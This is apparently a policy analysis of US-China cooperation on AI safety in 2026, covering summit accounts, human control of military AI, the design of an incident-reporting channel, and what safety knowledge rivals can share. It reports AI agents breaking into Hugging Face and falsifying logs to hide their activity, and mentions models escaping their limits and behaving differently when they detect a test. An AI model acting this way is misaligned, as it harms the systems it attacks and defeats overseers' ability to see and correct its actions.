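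Much of what was reported next, in November, comes only from the Chinese government. On the 10th, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* adds that, by Beijing's account, Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence". Xinhua's account does not mention the session of the AI dialogue that both governments had scheduled for that month.

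The next day in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, and said superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

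| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it on 10 November | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed | Xi wants AI always under human control; Xinhua does not mention military AI |
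| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them on 20 November without details | Xi called for communication and coordination on safety |

Bessent may well be right about the military understanding, which would extend the one from Lima. But he first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering any "major military operation". The first version would affect thousands of routine choices, while the second might affect only the start of a campaign. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

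A rule that a person must be involved could also mean very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target would satisfy the rule but have little control over the decision. Sun's suggestion for nuclear weapons would help. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he would break the use of a weapon into steps and look for the risks at each one. The two countries could then say at which steps a person must decide and what information that person must have. Sun acknowledges that compliance would still be hard to verify.

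Trump's offer of guardrails also has limits. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he promised to block "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he called for care with the technology's "bad elements". Interfax-Ukraine reports the speech as a categorical rejection of international control. The offer and the speech are consistent if he would accept bargains with Xi but not a world body with authority over American companies. That position would rule out the international institutions that MIRI and Forethought propose, though perhaps not a narrow rule that each country enforces on its own developers.

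The publicly reported steps since then have been domestic. On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord and set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such measures could also help with an incident channel, because a company has to notice an accident before anyone can report it.

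### How an incident channel would work

The U.S. and Chinese governments have announced a channel without saying what it is for. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody knows which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists who spoke to VOA described what the channel would need.

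The first requirement is reporting inside each country. Paul Triolo, the analyst who considers the chip controls a failure, says both governments would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries already have some reporting rules. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules give operators of critical networks an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but they are written more for victims of attacks than for developers whose models have bypassed their limits.

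The two governments would then need a threshold. Triolo suggests setting it at an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a higher one, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

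Each country also needs a contact point staffed at all hours by people who can understand a technical report. Triolo thinks existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could provide one. For the United States, CAISI would be an obvious choice, but it is part of the department that enforces the chip controls, so Chinese officials might hesitate to send it details of their companies' failures.

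The remaining problem is protecting secrets, on which Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend. A warning could say when the incident happened, which networks were affected, how a victim could recognise the intruder, and whether the developer had stopped it. It would not need to include the model's design, the flaws the model exploited elsewhere, or the instructions that started it. Cold War officials solved a simpler version of this problem with the Norwegian cipher machine.

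The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these parts would fit together. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to reports that VOA cites. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese investigators would have spent a week seeing evidence of hundreds of coordinated intruders running on American models and covering their tracks, as they might in a state attack. Beijing could have used the channel to ask what was happening, but American officials would not have known either.

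Whether this break-in would trigger a warning depends on the threshold. It would qualify under Triolo's test but might not under Chan's, because it caused little damage. A low threshold would produce more warnings and give both sides practice, but companies would object to revealing every failure to a rival. With a high threshold, staff might use the channel for the first time during a crisis.

A warning also has to be believable, because a government could attack on purpose and call it an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a victim initially thinks an attack is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. It expects a warning after 80% of accidents and a false claim of an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks.

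| Share of accidents reported in time | Chance the attack was deliberate, after a warning | Chance it was deliberate, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27% | 78% |
| 40% | 43% | 54% |

If companies report quickly, a warning is reassuring but silence is suspicious, so an accident that nobody has noticed would be more dangerous than it was before the channel existed. If companies report slowly, the victim learns little from either a warning or silence. States using a channel therefore need good detection at home and a way to say "we are checking" before anyone knows the cause.

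Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, thinks that when states distrust each other, one of the main dangers of AI is that they will confuse accidents with attacks. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she recommends exercises in which officials practise responding to a system failure that might look hostile. These exercises would cost little and could be held before the two governments agree on a threshold.

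### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Helping a rival avoid accidents means sharing knowledge it could use for other purposes, whereas an alert reports a single event. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) consider three dangers of such help in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example through access to people and systems. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable, because these dangers are smaller there than in other kinds of safety research.

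Rivals have a particular reason to work together on verification methods, such as record-keeping chips, because neither would trust a design the other made alone. Knowing an agreed protocol, such as one for how a developer responds when a model escapes its limits, does not help anyone build a stronger model.

Their three dangers suggest a rough order for other kinds of knowledge:

| What a country might share | Benefit to the rival's safety | What else the rival might gain |
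|---|---|---|
| When to test a model and who can stop its release | Better decisions | Very little |
| A warning that models behave differently when they detect a test | Researchers know what to look for | A hint of how capable the models are |
| The questions in a test of hacking or biological knowledge | A ready-made test | Training material, and a guide to what is dangerous |
| A training method that makes models follow instructions | More controllable models | More useful models |
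| Access to an unreleased model | Direct study of its faults | Much of the capability itself |

The fourth row describes a serious difficulty. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. Developers later used it to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT. A country that shares a better way to control AI may therefore also help a rival build a better product. This is a smaller worry if safety is the main concern, because a rival's uncontrolled model threatens everyone. But an official who thinks every month of the lead counts would object to sharing.

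Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could fall in the first row or the third. Officials could keep their test questions secret and still describe how long they test a model and what result would stop its release. Each side would then be unsure how hard the other's tests were. The two sides could reduce that uncertainty by writing a few tests together on harmless tasks and comparing results.

Nuclear history offers examples of both easy and difficult sharing. In a December 1962 speech, an American defence official, John McNaughton, described locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. He could explain the idea without revealing how the locks worked. Sharing involved closer contact in the 1990s, when American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. That work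 ended amid accusations, published by a congressional committee in 1999, that China had stolen American weapons designs. Close contact between experts was the most useful part of the programme, but spying scandals made that contact impossible to defend.

When distrust between the United States and China is high, written exchanges and public research would survive a spying allegation better than visits to each other's laboratories.

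### Whether controls help the talks or harm them

Supporters of controls argue that a country under pressure has more reason to bargain. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right about China's hopes, tighter controls could make Beijing more willing to accept limits, as supporters argue, or only more suspicious of them.

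The United States has relaxed controls in a bargain before. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended its broader controls on rare earths. Each government gave up a restriction to recover supplies it needed, and neither asked for a limit on AI. In November 2026 Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the military understanding and that chip restrictions would stay in place. Trump said he would sell China only older chips, or none. Neither man offered to trade chips for safety commitments, so for now the controls serve mainly to preserve the American lead.

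This leverage may not last. Trump said that if America does not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", and Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect the same. If Bessent is right that China's chipmakers are many years behind, Washington still has some years to bargain.

The opposing view is that controls destroy the trust that talks require. Xiao argues that talk of a race makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile and makes it politically hard for a leader to cooperate without appearing to concede. In the Tsinghua volume, she warns that if governments treat every advance as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, safety cooperation becomes difficult just when they need it most. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says Washington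 must deal with the "negative factors" it has introduced, including the rule of 16 November.

These authors work at institutions close to the Chinese government, which wants the controls lifted, so they have an interest in presenting them as an obstacle. The dates of the talks do not support the strongest form of their claim:

| American restriction | Nearby step towards cooperation |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Declaration |
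| 14 May 2024: higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars | 14 May 2024: talks in Geneva |
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory | 16 November 2024: agreement in Lima on nuclear weapons |
| 16 November 2026: limits on remote access to chips | 19 November 2026: summit in Shenzhen |

China kept talking in all four cases, and in three of them it did so on the same day as a new restriction or within about two weeks of one. But the steps in the right-hand column required little of China. None required it to reveal how many chips it had or to stop building anything. These cases show that controls are compatible with declarations and conversations, but not what China might have agreed to without the controls. The two countries have never tried to negotiate a limit on training, so there has been no failed negotiation to blame on the controls.

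Xiao's recommendations require less trust than her diagnosis suggests. She wants the two governments to separate managing risk from competing over capabilities, and to start with small steps even while they distrust each other. Sun agrees that both countries have strong reasons to cooperate in less sensitive areas, and would leave detailed military matters for later. McGuire also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. All three therefore recommend much the same next step, although McGuire is an American who supports the controls and Xiao and Sun are Chinese scholars who dislike American containment.

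An incident channel between the US and China works whether or not China can buy Nvidia's H200 chips, just as the Washington-Moscow hotline worked while CoCom, the Western export-control group, restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union. A limit on training would be harder to agree on, because China would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones. Washington could promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls, or it could allow China a fixed number of chips under inspection. Either step would significantly change the controls, and a supporter who values them for preserving the US lead would probably reject it.

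Safety cooperation might also remove some of the reasons for restrictions. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that both governments are moving towards banning each other's models because each fears attacks or surveillance. Bans would be expensive, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service through which companies choose among AI models. He proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that independent auditors test models from every country against them. A model that passed could be sold in both the US and China.

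His plan would help trade in finished models more than trade in chips, which the United States restricts because of what China might build with them later. An auditor can test an existing model but cannot certify how a country will use its chips in five years. The plan would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because users can alter them after the test. The two governments could still try it on a small scale without changing the export controls, starting with a common test for one kind of risk.

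Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January. The new Congress takes office in January, and The Straits Times reports that Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls. If China then suspends the AI dialogue in protest, that will strengthen the case that controls destroy cooperation.
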